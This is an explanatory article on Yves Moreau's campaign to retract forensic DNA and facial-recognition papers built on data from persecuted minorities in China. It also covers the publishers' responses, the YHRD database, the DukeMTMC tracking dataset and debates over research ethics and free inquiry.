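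A search of published articles would miss secret work, so the count cannot rule out a closer relationship. It does show less public evidence than the headlines suggested. Moreau also found no substantial evidence that China was systematically collecting foreigners' DNA profiles for its police. He was more concerned about photographs taken in May 2017 of a screen at BGI's gene bank in Shenzhen. The screen showed 1.99 million samples in the global database for the prenatal test. He took the photographs as a strong sign that researchers in China could then see data from foreign customers.

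On 28 October 2026 the US government acted on the Xinjiang allegation, banning imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology over claims that they had collected genetic material used to track persecuted minorities. The news agency AFP reported the ban in *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies over forced labour concerns* (2026).

### How he challenges a paper

Moreau periodically runs an automated search for papers on sensitive topics, then looks for signs that the police were involved. The clearest sign is a co-author who works for a public security bureau, the usual name for a Chinese police authority. Of the 96 papers that he and others had reported to publishers by January 2024, 60% had at least one co-author from law enforcement. For other papers, police officers had helped collect the samples.

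Moreau noticed less obvious clues in a 2022 PLoS ONE paper on Tibetans. The researchers had blotted blood onto cards, as police forces tend to do, and he recognised a co-author from papers he had already reported. He asked the editors to find out whether the Tibetans had given informed consent. The publisher, PLOS, retracted the paper three months later because the authors' documents had not settled its doubts about consent and ethical approval.

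His requests often go beyond consent. In March 2021 he wrote to Suzanne Hart, editor-in-chief of Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine, about 13 papers, and later raised the number to 18. He pointed out that the journal, which mostly publishes medical research, had carried only two forensic genetic studies from outside China since it was founded in 2013. He asked for a full ethical reassessment covering the Declaration of Helsinki's rules on vulnerable groups and the possible harm from the research, according to *Ethics in editorship* (2025) by Joris Veltman, who was a member of the journal's editorial board.

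If an editor does not act, Moreau writes to the whole board and then to the publisher. He has also filed a freedom-of-information request with a university and complained to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an industry body that advises journals. COPE did not help him much, because it reviews only whether a journal followed proper procedure and leaves the decision to the journal.

### Consent and complicity

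Moreau makes two arguments for retraction. The one about consent runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent is free only if a person can safely refuse.
2. In Xinjiang and Tibet, the authorities persecute the people whom these papers describe, and someone who refuses them risks arrest.
3. Police officers co-wrote many of the papers or helped to collect the samples.
4. A signed form therefore does not show free consent, and a journal that requires consent should retract the paper.

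Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist whom police detained in Xinjiang in 2013, has described giving blood without being free to refuse. During his 15 months in detention, he signed letters stating that he was giving it freely. "How don't we sign it?" he asked Nature. "We are prisoners." He believes that people outside prison do not refuse either, and that no consent form from Xinjiang since about 2014 deserves trust. If he is right, police authorship strengthens the case against a paper but is not essential to it, because a paper without police authors would still lack reliable evidence of consent.

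The other argument is about complicity. Mass DNA collection helps the state control a persecuted population, research on that population's DNA serves the same system, and publication in an international journal gives the researchers professional credit. Journals should therefore refuse to publish such research, even if every donor had taken part willingly. Moreau told The Intercept that a focus on consent is too narrow.

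Publishers have mostly acted on the consent argument, which is easier to apply. An editor can ask for a consent form and check whether it matches the study. To decide that a paper strengthens an oppressive system, the editor has to judge a government's conduct and guess how its police will use a table of genetic markers. The limits of such a rule would also be hard to set. In The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities*, Veronika Lipphardt, a historian of science at the University of Freiburg, called China the clearest example but pointed out that police elsewhere, including in democracies, have collected a lot of DNA from marginalised groups in similar ways. Moreau accepts that other groups, such as the Roma, face the same problem, but he has concentrated on China because of the scale of collection there and because minorities are heavily over-represented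 in Chinese forensic papers.

### A disputed case: the Scientific Reports paper

The facts relevant to the consent argument were uncertain for a 2018 paper in Scientific Reports on DNA from 1,842 people from four ethnic groups in Xinjiang. Its co-authors included Dennis McNevin, an Australian forensic geneticist, and Atif Adnan, then at China Medical University. After Moreau complained in 2022, the publisher, Springer Nature, removed the individual genetic data from the paper's supplement but left the paper in place. McNevin showed Nature emails indicating that the authors had added those data only because the editor at Scientific Reports had asked for them.

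Moreau also used a freedom-of-information request to ask McNevin's former university how the team had collected the samples. McNevin asked Adnan, who replied by email that a police officer had been present while donors consented and gave samples. He added that some donors had given a thumbprint while a local guide, a doctor or a police officer, signed for them. Adnan later told Nature that neither had happened in this study and that he did not know why he had mentioned an officer.

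McNevin said he had no evidence of coercion and that, as far as he knew, the police had not analysed the data and could not access them. He also said police in China often help with this sort of research. Moreau replied that the "simple presence of a police officer" in a persecuted community makes any consent void.

The editors retracted the paper on 17 June 2024. According to the *Retraction Note* (2024), an officer "may have been present", and this may have compromised the donors' freedom to decide. McNevin and Adnan disagreed with the decision. The editors did not find that anyone had been forced, so in effect they put the burden of proof on the authors. That is hard on McNevin, who was not accused of coercing anyone and had to rely on a colleague's changing account. But a rule requiring proof of coercion would be almost impossible to apply, because a donor who was afraid to refuse the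 police would hardly feel free to complain to a journal.

MDPI, a Swiss publisher, took a different view of seven papers in its journal Genes and kept them all, because the authors had supplied their ethics documents and the review boards had confirmed that these were valid. For one of the papers, researchers from an academy under China's Ministry of Justice had taken blood from 98 members of the Hui, a Muslim minority. MDPI showed that the paperwork was genuine, but it did not address Moreau's objection that genuine paperwork proves little when the donor cannot refuse.

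China's government rejects the criticism. A representative told Nature that China is "a country governed by law" and that the law protects the privacy of all citizens, whatever their ethnic background. The government also says its operations in Xinjiang are aimed at terrorism, but neither statement addresses what happens to people who refuse to give blood.

### Resignations and retractions

The day after Moreau wrote to Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine, Hart promised a response, but none came for months. Moreau took the matter to the whole board in June 2021. Several members had not known the papers existed, and eight of the 25 soon resigned. Nature reports nine resignations, but Veltman, who was on the board at the time, also counts eight. Veltman stayed to keep up the pressure and left after the retractions.

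The publisher, Wiley, retracted all 18 papers in February 2024. Hawkins (2024), in *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns*, reported that this was thought to be the largest mass retraction over human rights. The journal gave narrower grounds in its *Retraction* notice (2024) for a study of Mongolians in Xinjiang, stating that the consent documents did not match the research and did not allow the authors to share the data publicly. Wiley also withdrew the data, and the authors disagreed with the retraction. Another *Retraction* notice (2024) concerns a paper on Han Chinese, the country's majority, so not all 18 papers were about minorities.

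Retractions usually come slowly:

| Journal | First complaint | Retraction | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genetics | June 2020 | December 2021 | 1 |
| PLoS ONE | About October 2022 | January 2023 | 1 |
| Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine | March 2021 | February 2024 | 18 |
| Scientific Reports | 2022 | June 2024 | 1 |
| Forensic Sciences Research | Late 2023 | By November 2025 | 3 |

Wiley blamed the delay on translation and on the number of people and institutions involved. Moreau calls such delays "editorial misconduct" and suspects that publishers fear for their business in China. There is some evidence for this in the case of David Curtis, the editor of another Wiley journal, who resigned after the company refused to print a letter, which Moreau had also signed, about a possible boycott of Chinese papers. Wiley's managers had said that printing it could cause trouble for their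 China office, but this does not prove that the same worry delayed the investigations.

*Forensic Sciences Research* belongs to China's Academy of Forensic Science, which answers to the Ministry of Justice. Oxford University Press took over publishing it in 2023 and soon received complaints about three papers. The publisher retracted two of them and announced that it would stop publishing the journal after the 2025 volume, according to Cherwell's *Oxford University Press ceases publication of Chinese-owned journal following ethical concerns* (2025). One of the journal's editors replied that its foundations were strong, so it may well continue elsewhere.

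The journal retracted the third paper, a study of Uyghur DNA, on 13 November 2025. Its authors had stated that Danish law did not require them to get ethical approval, but the publisher could not confirm this, according to the notice, *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025). The authors disagreed with this retraction as well.

By January 2024, before the Wiley retractions, publishers had retracted only 12 of the 96 reported papers, some of which were on facial recognition. They had closed seven cases without action and were still investigating 74 papers, 47 of which carried no warning. Moreau said he had found hundreds more that he had not yet reported. A further 23 retractions bring the total to at least 35. They comprise the 18 Wiley papers, one in Scientific Reports, three in Forensic Sciences Research and a Xinjiang study that Frontiers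 withdrew (*Retraction*, 2024). Some of these cases began with complaints from people other than Moreau.

Retractions may also push the research into other journals rather than stop it. Moreau thinks that researchers turned to Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine because specialist forensic journals had become more careful. That journal has excluded forensic genetics from its scope since 2023. Springer Nature and MDPI have told their editors to take extra care with studies of vulnerable groups, which could prevent more bad papers than retractions do.

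### The YHRD database

The study that Human Genetics retracted in 2021 covered nearly 38,000 men, and at least nine of its 30 authors worked for Chinese police forces or police academies. One of its lead authors, Lutz Roewer, also ran the Y-Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database (YHRD) in Berlin. Anyone could still query the men's profiles in that database after the retraction. The database now holds about 350,000 anonymous profiles, and by Moreau's count 132,000 of them, or 38%, come from men in China.

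Police and courts use YHRD to judge how strong a match is as evidence. Suppose one man in 5,000 across a country has a certain Y profile, but one in 50 has it in an isolated valley. A match is then weak evidence against a suspect from the valley, and a court with no data from there would overrate it. Leaving minorities out of the database could therefore harm them too. But police can also use the database to guess where an unknown man comes from, and from that his ethnicity.

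In October 2023 the Charité hospital, which had hosted the database until the end of 2022, told Moreau that YHRD had removed the data from the retracted study. But thousands of the same profiles had also appeared in earlier papers, and these stayed online. Elsevier was still investigating 23 of those papers in January 2024. One of YHRD's administrators, Sascha Willuweit, said it had also taken ancestry information out of the public database and tightened its consent rules, according to The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show* (2022).

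Geneticists disagree about which other data sets should be removed. An advisory board of the International Society for Forensic Genetics recommended in 2023 that curators examine each data set and discard it if there is a high chance that the donors did not consent, except for data from before 1997. Maria De Ungria, a population geneticist in the Philippines, thinks that the Uyghurs' own wishes should count, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project was preparing a statement that they are not willing participants. Martin Zieger, a forensic geneticist in Bern, would rather rely on retractions for lack of consent than on a statement from a community. Moreau goes further and regards every forensic database built from indiscriminate collection as harmful, because he sees it as part of a "structure of social control that terrorizes a population".

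## His objections to research on facial recognition and tracking

In 2019 Moreau extended his campaign from DNA to faces because of one paper on ethnic facial recognition, software that classifies faces by ethnic group. In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of a face that best distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans, three of China's minorities.

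### The Dalian face study

The researchers photographed 300 students, 100 from each group, at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities in north-eastern China. Software marked points on each face, and the researchers considered the distances between every pair. Even 70 points would give 2,415 distances, so they used an algorithm to pick those that helped to separate the groups without duplicating one another. From these they constructed three T-shaped regions of the face. Using the best region, which included the eyes, nose and mouth, they identified the right group 78% of the time, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

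The students had posed in good light, facing the camera, and none of them belonged to the Han majority, so the study didn't show that the method could pick out a Uyghur on a Chinese street. Coda Story found an earlier paper by other researchers, from a 2016 Chinese biometrics conference, on telling Uyghur faces from Han ones.

Hardly anyone noticed the Dalian study until May 2019, when a doctoral student, Os Keyes, posted its abstract on Twitter. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, told critics that the paper had passed a strict editorial process and that the journal did not support malicious uses of the method. Moreau found this response dismissive. He contacted Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who had founded the advocacy group Tech Inquiry, and in September they and two other scientists asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper.

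They objected to the potential for abuse and to how the authors discussed race, according to a news report reposted on the blog chinhdangvu1. Poulson said the students' consent would not have been enough, because the work was meant to improve surveillance of all Tibetans and Uyghurs. Moreau makes the same complicity argument about DNA.

### Wiley's defence

Wiley refused in November 2019. It replied that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology". It added that developers had designed facial recognition mostly with white faces, and that the technology would benefit from a wider range of subjects.

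The point about white faces is a good argument for research on recognising individuals, but the Dalian study was about sorting people into groups. Wang and colleagues had tested their T-shaped regions on a standard set of faces and found them unsuitable for ordinary face recognition, so the method would not help a phone recognise its Uyghur owner.

Moreau answered the distinction between a technology and its application by saying that the application already existed. He told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that several Chinese suppliers were selling software they claimed could tag people in video by ethnicity, and Uyghurs in particular. He thought this made the danger so obvious that the authors could not rely on their good intentions. IPVM lists such products from Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision, including some that alert the police whenever a camera films someone who looks Uyghur.

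But Coda Story found no evidence that the police or any company had used the study's results. Companies that already sold ethnicity detection may not have needed a method that was right 78% of the time on posed photographs. Moreau's argument therefore shows that harmful use was foreseeable, but not that this paper made it more likely. Wiley's distinction is still weak here, because it suits a method with many uses and the authors suggested few: anthropology and, for face recognition in general, border control, customs and public security.

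The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* raises another difficulty for Wiley. The publisher accepted that the students' informed consent mattered, but the students could give it only if they knew what the researchers wanted their faces for. An editor who checks consent therefore already has to consider how someone might use the work.

### A warning but no retraction

Wiley eventually acted on a narrower problem, which was when the photographs had been collected. The authors said they had collected them in 2014, but images from the same set seemed to have appeared in a 2010 article, and a 2018 article gave the collection date as 2012. The authors could not explain the conflicting dates, so the journal published an expression of concern in 2020.

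One of the authors, Wanquan Liu, had worked at Curtin University in Australia. In August 2021 Curtin found that Liu had not obtained informed consent or the necessary ethical approval, and asked Wiley to retract the paper. The university told Reuters that Liu had done the research without its knowledge, Needham reported. Moreau gave IPVM the university's letter and the documents the authors had sent to Wiley. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and did not tell the students that the study would identify ethnic groups. Dalian Minzu University's approval letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper.

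Wiley did not do what Curtin asked. In January 2022 it removed the university's name from the paper and stated that Dalian Minzu had given ethical approval, in a note also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). The latest notice, *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (20 March 2024), adds that a 2012 master's thesis seems to contain at least one of the facial images, which would be impossible if the authors had taken them all in 2014. Wiley kept the warning on the paper but did not retract it, although it had retracted the 18 DNA papers only a month before this notice.

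### The IEEE papers and "criminal" faces

The IEEE, a large American association of engineers that publishes journals and conference papers, took stronger action on one of three papers on ethnic facial recognition. It put expressions of concern on two and retracted the third, which used the same kind of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean face data. According to IPVM, the IEEE said it retracted the paper because someone had deleted the database and the authors had not replied when asked about consent. Readers could no longer check the results, so the IEEE could retract the paper without deciding whether anyone should do such research.

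In 2020 the IEEE introduced a policy on consent but did not apply it to older papers, such as a 2017 paper from Xinjiang University that the IEEE published online. The researchers had begun to build a database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh faces, and they described the people in it as volunteers.

Moreau also helped get a paper retracted that claimed to predict from a face whether someone is a criminal. He did not name it, but it was probably "Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect", published in the Journal of Big Data in 2020. Hashemi and Hall withdrew it because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using biometric data (*Retraction to: J Big Data*).

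Moreau objects on scientific grounds to the labels used to train such a program. Researchers must mark each face "criminal" or "not criminal", and he asks what they base this on. A conviction depends on the law, the police and the courts as well as on what a person did. A program trained on convictions could therefore learn whom the police tend to arrest. He also fears that such software could permanently single out people with a criminal record.

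*The “Criminality from Face” Illusion* goes further and argues that no program can predict criminality from a face, and that apparent successes come from badly designed experiments. For example, if all the photographs of "criminals" come from the police and the rest come from another source, a program can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart.

### Tracking people across cameras

Person re-identification means recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. It lets an operator follow someone through a station or a city without knowing their name. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. The operator supplies one picture, and the program searches a gallery for the pictures whose lists are closest to that picture's list.

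Researchers train the network partly by showing it three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. A common version of the method uses this penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance to same person − distance to other person + margin)

Suppose the distances are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.3. The penalty is 0.2, so training adjusts the network to bring the matching pictures closer together and push the other one away. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.9, the penalty is zero. The method needs many pictures of the same people from several cameras, which are hard to get without filming the public.

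Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina made a popular collection of this kind, DukeMTMC. In 2014 they set up eight cameras on campus to film students walking between lectures, and released the footage in 2016. It contains more than 14 hours of video and shows about 2,000 people, some of them on their way into the university chapel. The US Army Research Laboratory helped fund the work, according to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021).

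Adam Harvey, who traces how such collections spread, examined more than 100 papers that had used the footage. About twice as many citations came from China as from the United States. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that the Chinese users included two military academies and the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. The New York Times had named all four companies as suppliers of facial recognition software to police tracking Uyghurs. The US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft had links to other projects that used the footage.

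Duke withdrew the collection in 2019, after Harvey's work and a Financial Times investigation, when it emerged that the researchers had breached their ethics approval. But the university could not recall the copies others had downloaded or the smaller collections they had made from it.

In his April 2026 statement to the US congressional commission, Moreau gave preliminary figures on later use of the DukeMTMC footage. He and his colleagues had collected more than 3,000 articles from 2020 or later that mention it. They estimated that about three quarters, or at least 2,250, use the footage, and that more than 80% of these involve researchers from China. He called the footage "a major tool" for Chinese surveillance research and promised a detailed report after the summer. In early December, the front page of his website did not yet list one.

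The share from China is hard to interpret without knowing how much of all re-identification research is Chinese. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* notes that earlier studies had found that China produced the most papers on artificial intelligence, particularly in computer vision. It also warns that publication counts leave out classified work and companies' unpublished work.

Recent papers still use the Duke footage. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recognise people who are partly hidden by cars, trees or crowds. The researchers, from the University of Science and Technology of China, tested it on six collections, three of them derived from the Duke footage. The practice extends beyond China. Asperti and colleagues, most of whom work in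 Bologna, list DukeMTMC-reID among the typical tests in the field. Researchers have a practical reason to keep using a standard test, because without it they can't compare a new method directly with older ones.

That reason may be weaker than it looks. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) summarises a project by Pranav A at the University of Hamburg, which found that training on such datasets made programs no better at tracking pedestrians than a general-purpose image model. The programs had mostly learned the colour of people's clothes, and different people in the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. This strengthens the ethical case, since there is less benefit to weigh against the lack of consent. It is also less certain, given these results, that the Duke footage has helped the police as much as Moreau fears, although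 a system that confuses strangers can do harm too.

### From computer-vision papers to patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied the whole field of computer vision in a preprint that Nature published in 2025. They took more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference in the field and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, then searched the patents for words linked to surveillance, such as "iris", "criminal" and "facial recognition". Of the papers that led to patents, the share that led to at least one related to surveillance rose from 53% in the 1990s to 78% in the 2010s.

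They also read 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. Nature Asia (2025) reported that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in this random sample extracted data about people. Many authors called the people "objects", which makes it harder for readers to see what the work is for.

The percentages from the 1990s and 2010s cover only papers that patents cited, so they do not describe all computer-vision research. A keyword search can also pick up irrelevant patents, because lawyers often list every conceivable use of an invention and "iris" may appear in a patent for an eye examination. Many patents never become products, and extracting data about people is not always surveillance, since a driverless car has to detect pedestrians. The hand-read sample makes it unlikely that the keywords created the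 whole pattern, but it cannot show how many of the inventions were used to watch people.

Moreau told Nature that almost "the entire field is working on faces and gaits" and that nobody seemed to stop and ask what they were doing. That is an overstatement, because the field also includes work on robots, proteins and the climate. His more careful criticism was that people are adopting surveillance technology without much thought.

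### What he asks of computer scientists

Moreau wants computer scientists to treat any work on faces, fingerprints or DNA as research on human beings, with proper consent and ethical review. He thinks many of them see only "a bunch of pictures and data on the computer". He also wants them to consider what others could do with a method before they develop it. He says physicists had to face the atomic bomb and chemists had to face chemical weapons, but computer scientists have no comparable habit of examining their field's effects on society.

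He also asks them to object when their employer does something wrong, and to leave if necessary, because they can usually find another job. His example is Poulson, who resigned from Google over Dragonfly, its planned search engine for China. Others followed, and Google dropped the project. Moreau says a calm, polite explanation often persuades people that there is a problem. Engineers whose skills are in demand can follow this advice much more easily than students who depend on a supervisor, or anyone whose government punishes dissent.

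The main objection to Moreau's position appeals to free inquiry. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientists cannot accept artificial limits on what they study and that society, not the discoverer, must decide how to use a discovery. Pedrycz defended the Dalian paper on related grounds, arguing that facial recognition can do both good and harm and that a journal does not endorse the misuse of a method by publishing it.

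Moreau replies that free inquiry is one of his core values, but that it does not entitle scientists to do whatever they want when the threat is so large. He calls the belief that technology is neutral "moral disengagement". According to the Prindle Institute's summary, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless, and that outsiders cannot take over that duty because they do not understand the work well enough to foresee the danger.

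Neither reply settles who should decide or where to draw the line. Software that detects a person in the road has an obvious benefit, while software that sorts Uyghurs from Tibetans has almost none, and most research falls between the two. Moreau told IPVM that publishers should "block certain types of research from China". A rule about the type of research would be easier to defend than one about the country, since Americans filmed the Duke students with US military funding.
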